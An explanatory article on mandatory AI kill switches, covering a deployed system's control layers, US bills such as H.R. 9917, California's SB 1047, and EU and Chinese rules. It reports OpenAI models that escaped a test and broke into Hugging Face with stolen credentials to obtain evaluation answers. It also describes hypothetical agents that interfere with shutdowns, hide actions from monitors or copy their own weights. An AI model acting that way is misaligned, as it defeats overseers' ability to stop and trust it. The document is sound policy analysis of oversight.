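# Mandatory kill switches and individually disableable components for AI systems

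## What an AI kill switch is and what it can act on

An AI kill switch is any technical or organisational means by which people can promptly stop an AI system from operating. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes a company disabling or throttling a number of technical processes, at a level that depends on what has gone wrong, rather than pressing an off button, which large AI systems do not have. Since July 2026, members of the US Congress have introduced several bills that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep such means ready. Some proposals also cover switching off a single function while the rest of the system keeps working. What these measures can achieve depends on what a running AI system consists of.

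### The parts of a deployed AI system

A software company might subscribe to a coding assistant. Its programmers can ask the assistant questions or, in agent mode, give it a whole task, and it edits files and runs commands by itself until it has finished. The programmers see one product, but its parts are in different places and often belong to different owners.

The central component is the model, which is stored as a very large file of weights, the numbers that training produced. The file does nothing on its own. To run the model, a process called inference, the developer copies the weights into the memory of servers with specialised chips, which take in text and calculate a continuation piece by piece. A popular model runs on many of these inference servers at once, usually in several data centres, and each group of machines holds a complete copy of the weights.

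Users reach the servers through an interface, which can be a website, an app, or a connection that lets other companies' software send requests. The interface checks who is asking, limits how much each customer can use, and selects which version of the model receives the request. Filters, which are smaller models or sets of rules, inspect requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and block what the developer has forbidden.

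A language model by itself only produces text. In agent mode, an ordinary program repeatedly reads that text, runs any command in it, sends the result back to the model and requests the next step. This program may run on the developer's servers or on the programmer's laptop. What the program can affect depends on its tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a code repository, and on its credentials, the passwords and access keys it uses to log in to other services. All of this runs on chips and electricity, which the developer may own or rent from a cloud company.

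The assistant in this example is a hosted model, meaning its weights stay on servers the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computers can run a copy without using the developer's interface, filters or servers.

### What stops and what keeps running

Suppose the programmer has told the agent to convert her company's customer database to a new format. The agent has started a six-hour conversion script on the company's rented cloud server, and the script is corrupting the records. People could intervene at any of several control layers.

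| What people switch off | What stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The user account | This customer's requests, and with them the agent's next step | The script; every other customer's agents |
| The function (agent mode) | Agents for all customers | The script; ordinary chat, in which the model can still write the same commands for a person to paste into a terminal |
| The agent's loop | This one agent | The script; any further agents or scheduled jobs that it started |
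| The agent's credentials | New logins to the database and the repository | The loop, whose commands now fail; the script, if it logged in earlier |
| The model | Every answer and every agent that depends on this model | The script; the developer's other models; copies on servers outside the developer's control |
| The chips | Everything on those machines, including unrelated models | The script; copies in other data centres, which take over the traffic |
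| The power supply | The whole building, once its backup generators are off too | The script, if it runs elsewhere; copies in other buildings |

The conversion script can keep running after any of the switches in the table is used, because it is an ordinary program that no longer needs the model and runs on a computer the AI developer does not control. The programmer's company could end it in seconds by stopping the process on its own server, provided somebody there knows the process exists. None of these switches repairs the records already corrupted. Stopping an AI system does not necessarily stop the harm it has started, and that task may fall to people who have never dealt with the developer.

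Switches further down the table are less targeted. Suspending an account affects one customer, while stopping the model also takes the assistant away from everyone who was using it harmlessly. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that workflows built on a model could be disrupted overnight if it became unavailable. Switches at the lower layers are not reliably more effective, because engineers design hosted services to survive the loss of a server or even a data centre. Cutting off one set of chips may therefore change nothing that a user would notice.

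Some layers may also be missing when a shutdown is needed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Anadolu, the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. This happened during an internal evaluation, so there was no customer account to suspend, and closing the public interface would not have stopped them. The remaining places to intervene were the loop, the model, the machines and whatever Hugging Face could block on its own systems.

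Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, so anyone wanting to shut it down would first have to find all of it. That is a serious problem for open-weight models and for small models built into devices. It is less of a problem for a hosted frontier model, whose developer should know where its own copies are running, unless somebody steals the weights.

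### Four demands in one phrase

Politicians and journalists use "kill switch" for at least four demands, and a company could meet some of them without the others.

The simplest kill switch requirement is that a company be able to stop its AI system. The company doesn't need to understand how the model works, because whoever controls the servers can halt them. Most of the difficulty is organisational. The company needs a list of every place where the model runs, and someone on duty at all hours with the access and authority to stop it.

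Disabling one part is a different engineering problem, and its difficulty depends on the part. Agent mode and the web browser are separate programs that the developer can disconnect from the model. A skill such as finding flaws in software can't be deleted as a separate file, because training spreads it through the weights with everything else the model has learned. The developer can try to block the skill's use with filters outside the model, or try to change the weights. Either way, success is harder to confirm than it is when a server has been shut down.

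The bills differ on whether companies would have a legal duty to obey a shutdown order. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the companies decide when to use it, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (A News, 2026). Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The company would still operate the controls, Anadolu notes, and the department would get no direct access to its servers. A developer that has published its model's weights could comply fully with an order and still stop only its own copies, because it doesn't control the copies others hold.

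The remaining demand is proof that the control works. A company may believe that it can shut a model down within minutes and be wrong, because nobody has tried it with thousands of agents in the middle of their tasks. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a company that sells data-security software, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The figure covers organisations that use agents, not the laboratories that build models. Some of those organisations may have a switch that works, but without a test they have no evidence that it does.

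Lieu's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers all four, but not equally. It would require companies to be able to stop their systems, create a power to order a stop, and require an audit only after such an order. The department would have to consider, but not necessarily impose, a requirement that companies be able to disable single capabilities. Anadolu's otherwise careful account wrongly lists that last ability among those companies would have to maintain, an easy mistake when "kill switch" is used for all four.

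### Where the phrase comes from

Kill switches are much older than AI. Machine builders have long fitted emergency stops, such as the red button beside a conveyor belt or the cord that cuts a motorboat's engine when the driver falls overboard. Each of these stops a single machine, in one place, near the person who wants it stopped.

The European Parliament extended the idea to robots in its 2017 resolution *Civil law rules on robotics*, adopted by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Under the "Licence for Designers" in the annex, designers should integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. EUbusiness reported, while the text was still in committee, that the switches were meant to let people turn robots off in emergencies. Neither the licence nor the resolution was binding. The annex describes the code of conduct that the licence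 accompanies as voluntary, and Parliament could only use the resolution to ask the European Commission to propose a law.

Two other passages in the annex are more relevant today than the line about kill switches. One is an instruction for users to respect privacy, including by deactivating video monitors during intimate procedures, which means switching off one component while the robot keeps running. The other treats reversibility, the ability to undo the last action or a sequence of actions, as a necessary condition of control. A stop button cannot undo actions, so it would not help the programmer restore the half-converted database.

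In May 2024, journalists used the term "kill switch" for a different kind of promise, made when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, Sloan (2024) described the "kill switch" as a policy of halting development of models that passed certain risk thresholds, and noted that the agreement had no legal weight. Newsday (2024) likewise wrote that the companies would hit "the kill switch" in extreme cases.

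The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, do not contain the phrase "kill switch". The companies promise to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below them. This promise is about whether to go ahead. The companies also say that they will "further develop and deploy" systems only while the remaining risk stays under the thresholds, which a generous reader could take to cover withdrawing a model already in use. But no paragraph obliges a company to build the means of withdrawing a model, to obey anyone else's order to do so, or to show that a shutdown would work. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio read more into the text than it held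 when he welcomed the companies' commitments "to halt their models" where these present extreme risks.

The signatories did commit to publishing a safety framework. Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with such a policy by December 2025.

### Where the matter stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of the kill-switch bills. Lieu's was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and he wants a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. In the Senate, Kennedy tried on 16 September to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, so the Senate has not voted on the bill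 itself. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a mandate that might cover search engines and medical software. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards agency, NIST, develop standards for controlling agents.

Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with emerging support in both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a Republican is president. President Trump has so far preferred "self-policing". In September, he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits,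 according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Outside the United States, legislators have enacted narrower duties. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure in systems that it classes as high-risk.

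## What laws and bills require developers to build

No US federal law requires AI developers to keep a working way to stop their models, as Ted Lieu's office noted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, would create that duty. The fifteen-page House text would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defence arm.

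### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The bill applies a cost test to the AI system and further tests to the company behind it. A system is "covered technology" if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The test uses those prices regardless of what the developer actually paid, so a company that owns its chips cannot avoid the threshold by citing low internal costs.

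A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The duties apply only to companies that meet all of these conditions, so few companies are covered. A start-up with a very capable model and $300 million in sales would have no duties. Neither would a laboratory that trained a $1 billion model only for its own research, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt, whatever the system cost.

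The clause about products that incorporate a covered system widens the group somewhat. A company selling a coding assistant built on another developer's model could qualify if the assistant brought in $500 million a year. The company could close its customers' accounts and cut its own connection to the model, but it could not stop the model, which runs on the other developer's servers. The Secretary's rules would have to specify what such a company must do.

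The bill is less clear about unreleased models at companies that already sell other models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems offered to third parties, and notes that the Hugging Face breach began with a model OpenAI had not released. The definition of a covered entity supports that reading, because the entity must make "such technology" available to others. But the definition of covered technology contains only the $100 million test, and the duty to keep a stop control applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". A company that qualifies through one released model might therefore owe the duty for every model it has trained above the threshold.

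New models also raise the question of whether the bill counts revenue by model or by company. Suppose a laboratory releases a model in March 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December. If the bill counts revenue by model, the laboratory would have no duty for the new model until January 2028, because it earned nothing from it in 2026. By then, the laboratory may well have replaced it. If the bill counts revenue by company, 2026 sales of older models would be enough for the duty to apply in 2027. The second reading serves the bill's purpose much better, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence.

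The $100 million cost threshold also exempts larger training runs as computing power gets cheaper. A model that would have exceeded the threshold in one year could fall below it a few years later. Even an existing model could stop being covered, depending on which year's prices count.

The bill leaves such repairs to the Secretary, who would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would weigh, among other things:

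- the cost of compliance for small businesses;
- the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear fields;
- what the systems can do, and how developers make the weights available.

The reference to weights matters for open-weight models. It is unclear whether a downloadable file counts as a mechanism "similar" to a hosted service, and a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it directly. The Secretary could address both points by rule, but could not change the exemption for non-commercial use.

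### What a covered company would have to keep

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain four technical abilities:

- to stop inference of the covered system;
- to terminate users' access to it;
- to suspend access for an account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
- to shut the system down.

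The bill does not define "shut down". It lists stopping inference separately, so shutting down presumably goes further, for instance by also taking the surrounding agent software out of service. It cannot mean destroying the model, because a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights.

The ability to suspend a use pattern comes closest to disabling a single function. If customers were using a model to probe strangers' servers for weaknesses, the company would need a way to block that pattern without closing the service to everyone else. A violation of the law or of the company's own terms of service is enough, even if the risk isn't catastrophic. Suspension would restrict access, but the model would still have the skill, and the company would have to recognise the pattern each time it appeared.

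A different part of the bill covers disabling a capability. When writing the rules, the Secretary "shall consider" requiring a graduated framework of measures matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk. These could include slowing the system's inference, limiting user access or computing power, disabling or restricting a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. After considering all this, the Secretary could require only the four basic abilities and still comply with the bill.

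The text of the AI Kill Switch Act lists throttling as a measure to consider, not as a required ability. Lieu's office nevertheless says the bill requires companies to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, and MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* lists slowing a system as a duty. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also confuses required abilities with measures to consider.

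In an emergency, the Secretary could order any action proportionate to the incident, and disabling one capability might be the most proportionate. A company that had not built a way to do this would have to take a broader step, such as stopping the model for all its customers.

The four abilities also do not explicitly cover training, so a company would not clearly need a way to halt a training run. They set no maximum time to stop, although a shutdown that takes two days is of little use against an agent that works in minutes. The Secretary could set a time limit in the rules. The abilities do not cover processes that an agent has already started on other people's machines, like the conversion script that went on corrupting the customer database. Covering those would require placing a duty on someone other than the developer.

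CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems within 180 days of enactment, up to 90 days after the binding rules are due. Companies might therefore have to build their controls before those standards are published.

A covered company would also have to report a covered incident, such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, within 15 days of learning of it. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. The exemption should make companies more willing to give details, but outsiders would learn little about how often stop controls fail.

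### Penalties and the 30-day cure

After giving a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could fine it up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. In setting the amount, the Secretary would consider the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability and record, its good faith, and whether it had disclosed the problem voluntarily. The Secretary could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could sue in federal court even before a violation had occurred.

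How much these fines would hurt a company depends on its AI revenue. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so even the lower fine would exceed its daily revenue. A company with $50 billion a year in AI revenue earns about $137 million a day. The lower fine would be 1.5% of that, and the fine for defying an order would be about 15%. The company might accept the larger fine for a week or two rather than switch off its main product.

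The bill also does not count a minimal violation, or "a technical defect that results in a violation", as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This generous provision makes sense for routine faults. If an engineer finds in a drill that the shutdown command misses one data centre, the company can report and fix the fault without risking a fine, so it has less reason to avoid drills.

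However, the clause extends beyond routine faults because it covers only minimal violations but sets no similar limit on the size of a technical defect. Read literally, it could give a company 30 days to repair its switch without penalty, even if the faulty switch had kept the company from carrying out an emergency order. The period starts when the defect is discovered, so it never starts if the company never tests its switch. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, and Congress could exclude emergency orders from it.

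The bill does not limit its definitions to American companies, so a foreign developer with enough revenue could fall under the duty. The Secretary could investigate abroad as far as other applicable law allows, but collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the United States could be difficult.

### California's SB 1047

Much of this had a precedent in California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. That bill also used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, combined at first with a minimum of 10^26 training calculations, and it too required those carrying out a shutdown to consider disruption to critical infrastructure.

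SB 1047 would have imposed the duty much earlier, requiring a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. The bill defined a full shutdown as ending the covered model's training, as well as the operation of the model and all derivatives that the developer controlled. The requirement did not depend on the developer's customers or revenue. A research laboratory that offered its model to nobody would escape the AI Kill Switch Act, but it would have been subject to SB 1047 from the first day of training.

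Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with further training, and copies combined with other software. The shutdown duty covered only derivatives the developer controlled. If a developer published a model's weights and a stranger ran them on a rented server, the developer did not have to be able to stop that copy. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it.

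SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate models. These companies could then have stopped a model on their clusters even if the developer had refused or failed to act, provided they knew which machines to halt. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent requirement specifically for cloud companies.

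SB 1047 let the developer decide when to shut a model down but required a written safety protocol describing the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown. The bill gave no official a general power to order a shutdown, though the state's Attorney General could sue. If a violation caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

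In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The AI Kill Switch Act kept the cost test and added a revenue test, so the objection applies to it more strongly, although the Secretary's yearly revision of the definitions partly addresses it.

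### The other bills in Congress

Like SB 1047, Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would have the company build the control and decide whether to use it. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes the required mechanisms as ways for laboratories to slow down or halt their own AI agents.

On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy would introduce the bill the next day and that nobody in the Senate could name a date for a vote on any of its AI bills. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill that Wednesday, but Rand Paul blocked it and offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy turned down, A News reports. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, Kennedy conceded that his bill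 was imperfect but called it necessary. Neither his bill nor Representative Kean's House version has come to a vote on its substance.

Whether the mandate would reach search engines and medical software, as Paul worries, depends on how a law defines "advanced". H.R. 9917 defines it using two dollar figures. A hospital's small prescription checker would fall outside that definition, but if it ran on a covered model, an order to stop that model would still take the checker offline.

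The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on the organisations that use AI agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, summarises the bill. NIST would write guidance on keeping a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates each one, and monitoring them, including for data theft and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The organisation should also be able to allow, deny or revoke an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time.

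Of the federal proposals, this one comes closest to requiring individually disableable components. An organisation that followed the guidance could revoke an agent's right to write to a database but still let it read. In the database example, the programmer's employer would have had a list of its agents and a way to revoke their access, but it would still have needed to find the script that the agent had left running.

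Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the standards' safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, but for everyone else the standards would only be guidance. Backers include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell network security or internet-naming services and could expect business from such standards, so their praise is weaker evidence that the standards would work. Gottheimer's office announced the bill as introduced on 9 September. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills announced but not formally introduced.

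Two other bills would stop AI work mainly through government orders or bans, rather than a switch inside the company. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Because that power covers development, it could apply to unreleased models, which H.R. 9917 may miss. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. It provides for up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

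Of these, H.R. 9917 has gained the most useful political support. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, backed a kill-switch requirement alongside Lieu in October, MeriTalk reports. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, making him the fourth-ranking Democrat in the chamber. Moran will co-chair a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But if Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January, it lapses and the sponsors have to reintroduce it.

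### What states have done since

State actions since the summer have mostly stopped short of requiring a shutdown capability. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, the Associated Press reports. As described, the order does not revive SB 1047's shutdown clause. Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon came closer on 23 September, when she ordered safeguards for the AI that the state buys, including independent safety reviews and "consideration" of a kill switch for certain systems. These safeguards would work through purchasing contracts, and officials could consider a kill switch and decide against it.

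As introduced, the federal FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reports. The list does not include shutdown controls, so states might still be able to require them, but not outside audits of them. Trahan has since proposed pre-empting only the weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues note that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

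### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act is already law, but its requirement for a way to stop high-risk systems does not yet apply. These systems include AI that helps select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or manage water and electricity supplies. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

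H.R. 9917 does not include the idea of a safe state, although its provision for backup systems has a similar purpose. If AI controls the pumps of a water network, cutting it off at a random moment could leave a pump running against a closed valve. A safe halt might hold the pumps at a tested setting and hand control to an operator. The provider has to plan the safe halt when it designs the system, because the person pressing the button will have no time to work one out.

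Article 14 also differs from the American bills in who controls the switch. The American bills mostly give it to the developer, who stops a model for all its users. The EU gives it to the people who oversee one high-risk system, such as a bank's credit-scoring tool, and they stop only that tool. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model, the model stays available to everyone else.

If a provider has reason to consider that a high-risk system it has already sold breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. The duty does not depend on showing that an accident is imminent. The Act defines withdrawing a system as keeping further copies off the market, and recalling it as getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A correction could consist of removing one faulty function, so Article 20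 allows partial shutdown but does not require providers to build systems in separable parts.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and may first open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. If the provider fails to comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion. At $20 million a day, penalties under H.R. 9917 would take more than two months to reach a comparable sum.

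A provider can carry out an Article 93 request only if it has the means, but the article does not require providers to build them beforehand. A recall could hardly affect copies of published weights that others have already downloaded.

The articles also take effect on different dates. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which include asking a developer to withdraw a frontier model, began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 20. These duties, which include fitting a stop button, now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

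China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to intervene, mainly against unlawful content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers such content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar steps, and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must act against that user, for example by issuing a warning, restricting functions, or suspending or ending service. Providers need account-level and function-level controls to do this, but the measures do not require them to prove that they could stop the whole model in an emergency.

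### The requirements side by side

| Measure | Who is covered | What must be stoppable | Single functions | Who decides | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies offering systems with over $100 million in computing costs and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | Inference, user access, risky accounts and use patterns, the whole system | Only a measure to consider | The company; the Secretary after a covered incident | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions | In a House committee in late November |
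| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models with over $100 million in computing costs; operators of large clusters | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | No | The developer | 10% of training-compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of "advanced" models in the United States | The developer's own models and agents | None reported | The company | None reported | Fast-track blocked on 16 September; no vote on the substance |
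| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors; guidance for others | An agent's access, actions and interactions | Yes, for each agent | The organisation using the agent | None reported | Announced on 9 September; not passed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | The individual system, ending in a safe state | Not required | The people overseeing the system | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
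| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that breaches the Act | Possible as a correction | The provider | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Law; same dates as Article 14 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | The model's availability on the market | Possible as a restriction | The European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
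| China's Interim Measures, Article 14 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Unlawful output; service to offending users | Yes, for offending users | The provider | Set by other Chinese laws | In force since August 2023 |

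## What may trigger a shutdown and who may order one

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that plans for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use one, what it would shut off and what would justify using it. This criticism applies more to Senator Kennedy's bill than to the AI Kill Switch Act, which specifies a procedure, an official (the Secretary of Homeland Security) and a trigger (a "covered incident"). The Secretary's power would depend largely on how broad that term is.

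### What counts as a covered incident

The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds of covered incident, any of which would allow an emergency order. An incident does not count if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill also does not specify how sure the Secretary must be that an incident has occurred.

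**Interference with a shutdown.** Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down is the easiest incident to establish, because the company's records should show who sent the command and what each server did next. Engineers could use them to reconstruct events within hours, unless the system can edit those records. The bill does not require the AI system to be the saboteur, so a hacker or a defiant employee could also cause a covered incident. A clear case would be an agent that locks an engineer out of her account to stop her shutting down the model. It is doubtful whether a coding agent interferes with a shutdown if it finishes saving a file after a customer tells it to stop, because the customer was ending one task and the bill refers to shutting down "a covered technology".

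**Deaths or economic damage.** An incident also occurs when a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The case would be clear if a bank's AI agent deleted live accounts while tidying a database and the bank documented $300 million in losses. It would be harder if a model gave poor dosage advice in several hospitals and twelve patients died over four months, after doctors had approved each prescription. Officials would know the number of deaths but could need months more to establish whether the model had caused them.

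The conduct must be "unintended by a developer or operator", which leaves it unclear whether deliberate misuse counts. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power company, a court might decide that the attack meets this condition because the developer did not intend it. The harm must also have already happened, so the Secretary could not order a shutdown on this ground after nine deaths to prevent a tenth.

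The bill sets no minimum level of harm for shutting down a system that conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Investigators can often confirm a hidden action within hours by comparing the monitoring records with independent ones, such as a cloud company's network logs. They have no comparable record of an intention and would have to infer it from the model's behaviour and written reasoning, which could take weeks and end in disagreement.

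An agent clearly conceals an action if it switches off logging, copies a customer's files and switches logging back on. It is less clear whether a model conceals anything when it takes a shortcut and leaves it out of its summary to a monitoring program. Such omissions could be common in a widely used model, so if every one counted, the Secretary could find a covered incident at almost any time. Yet a model that hid a dangerous skill during a pre-release test would not cause a covered incident, because structured testing is excluded.

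The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. An agent that was supposed to fix software bugs but copied its own weights to a rented server would be a clear case, and access logs could reveal the transfer within hours. The agent that corrupted the customer database would probably not qualify, because it was pursuing its intended goal, although badly.

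It is unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, OpenAI's models were trying to obtain the answer sheets for an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI had arguably set them the goal of a high score, although it did not intend them to attack another company to get it. The attack also began during structured testing. The bill excludes red-teaming only if it takes place in a controlled environment, which the models had left, but it does not attach that condition to "other structured testing". Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion once a system acts outside its test environment.

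### How an emergency order would proceed

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The Secretary would then determine that a covered incident had occurred and order action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The action could be any of the four that companies must be able to carry out, or a narrower measure. The bill does not require the Secretary to hear from the company first or show it the evidence.

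The company would have to carry out three further duties as soon as practicable:

- preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how the system ran;
- notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them;
- confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

Without the weights and telemetry, investigators could not reproduce the incident, and the company could not easily show that the Secretary was wrong. After the confirmation, the department would have to verify compliance, for example through an audit or on-site inspection. It would also have to report the incident and the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

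If the Secretary issued an order at noon on 1 March, the company could petition for reconsideration until noon on 3 March. The petition would not pause the order. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and failure to respond would count as a refusal, so a company that filed at the deadline might wait until 8 March for an answer. The company would also have until 30 April to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order during a review, and the bill does not rule this out.

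The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. It gives only the company the right to petition, so a hospital that depended on the model would have to persuade the company to act or find grounds to sue under another law.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has already forced a company to take frontier models offline, without any kill-switch law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

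At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

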